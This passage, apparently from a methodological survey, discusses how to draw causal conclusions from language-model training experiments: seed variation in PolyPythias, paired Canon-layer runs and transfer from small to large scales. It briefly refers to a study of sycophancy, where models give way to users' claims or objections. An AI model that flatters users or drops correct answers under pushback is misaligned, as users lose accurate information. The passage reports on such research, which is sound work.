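These comparisons hold the base model constant, but each stage changes the data and the training method together. The stages also come in a fixed order, so the effect of the second stage applies only to a model that has already been through the first. The paper notes that its results don't show which part of a training recipe produces which behaviour. It also couldn't measure the change from the base model to the first stage for OLMo 2, because the base model stopped answering with a letter when the user objected.

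### Training again with a new seed

Even two models trained with the same recipe differ somewhat, because the random seed determines their starting weights and the order of their training data. If a feature changes scores by less than a new seed does, comparing one model with the feature to one without it can't detect the effect.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation by training 45 new versions of Pythia models. Together with the originals, these give ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally similar across seeds, except in two of the ten 410-million-parameter models, whose error jumped suddenly during training. Anyone who had trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of an unusual run.

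Two seeds can have similar total scores but give different answers to individual questions. The answers of two seeds agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A claim about particular questions therefore needs more seeds than a claim about average accuracy.

Repeating a training run shows how much of the variance between models is due to chance, but it doesn't show the effect of any feature that stays the same across runs. The models are also small, and on several benchmarks they did no better than guessing. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that larger models became similar again across seeds faster late in training, while the smaller ones never did. Seed variation may therefore be greater in small models than in large ones, although the two unusual Pythia runs occurred at the largest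 size tested.

### Changing one factor from the start

A researcher who trains models from scratch controls every recorded feature. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen of them form eight pairs used to test Canon layers, an addition to the usual architecture that mixes each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it. The two models in each pair share the same data, data order, seed and training schedule.

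The experiment covered four combinations of model size and token count, each with two runs with the new layers and two without. In all four, the worse run with the layers beat the better run without them on the average of 13 benchmarks. If the layers made no difference and the runs were interchangeable, this would happen once in 6⁴ = 1,296 studies. The layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to the average, and at 8 billion parameters, models with the layers needed about 30% fewer training tokens to reach the same MMLU score.

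This is much stronger evidence of a cause than a coefficient from released models, but it has limits. The recipe also changes how the model represents word order, so the measured effect is that of the combination. All 16 models trained on the same collection of text, and other data might give a different result. An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. This tests whether the result depends on the learning rate, but doesn't measure variation between seeds.

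### How far do small runs carry over?

A small experiment can miss a real effect. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens, variation between seeds mostly hid the benefit of Canon layers, and Allen-Zhu could measure it clearly only with at least ten times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues' confirmatory runs on code and web text stopped at 10 billion tokens, so the tiny differences they found in language ability are weak evidence about fully trained models.

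The type of test matters as well as the size of the run. Allen-Zhu first found the benefit of Canon layers in models with fewer than 100 million parameters, using artificial tasks designed to test one skill at a time. Results on these tasks predicted the later results better than standard benchmarks at 1.3 billion parameters did. Even the 8-billion-parameter models couldn't reliably combine two simple facts about birth years without writing out their reasoning, so runs of that size can't be used to rank architectures on this skill.

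Other findings held across the scales that researchers tested. The gain from matching pretraining data to benchmarks was consistent across a thousandfold range of compute. In the sycophancy study, most models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but checks on models with up to 72 billion gave similar results for claims in the prompt. Researchers can be more confident that a result will hold for larger models if they have measured the effect at several sizes and it shows no sign of shrinking or reversing.

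Developers have since built similar layers into two models with 535 and 975 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as the largest model in the Canon experiments, but adopting the layers doesn't alone show how much they contribute at that size.
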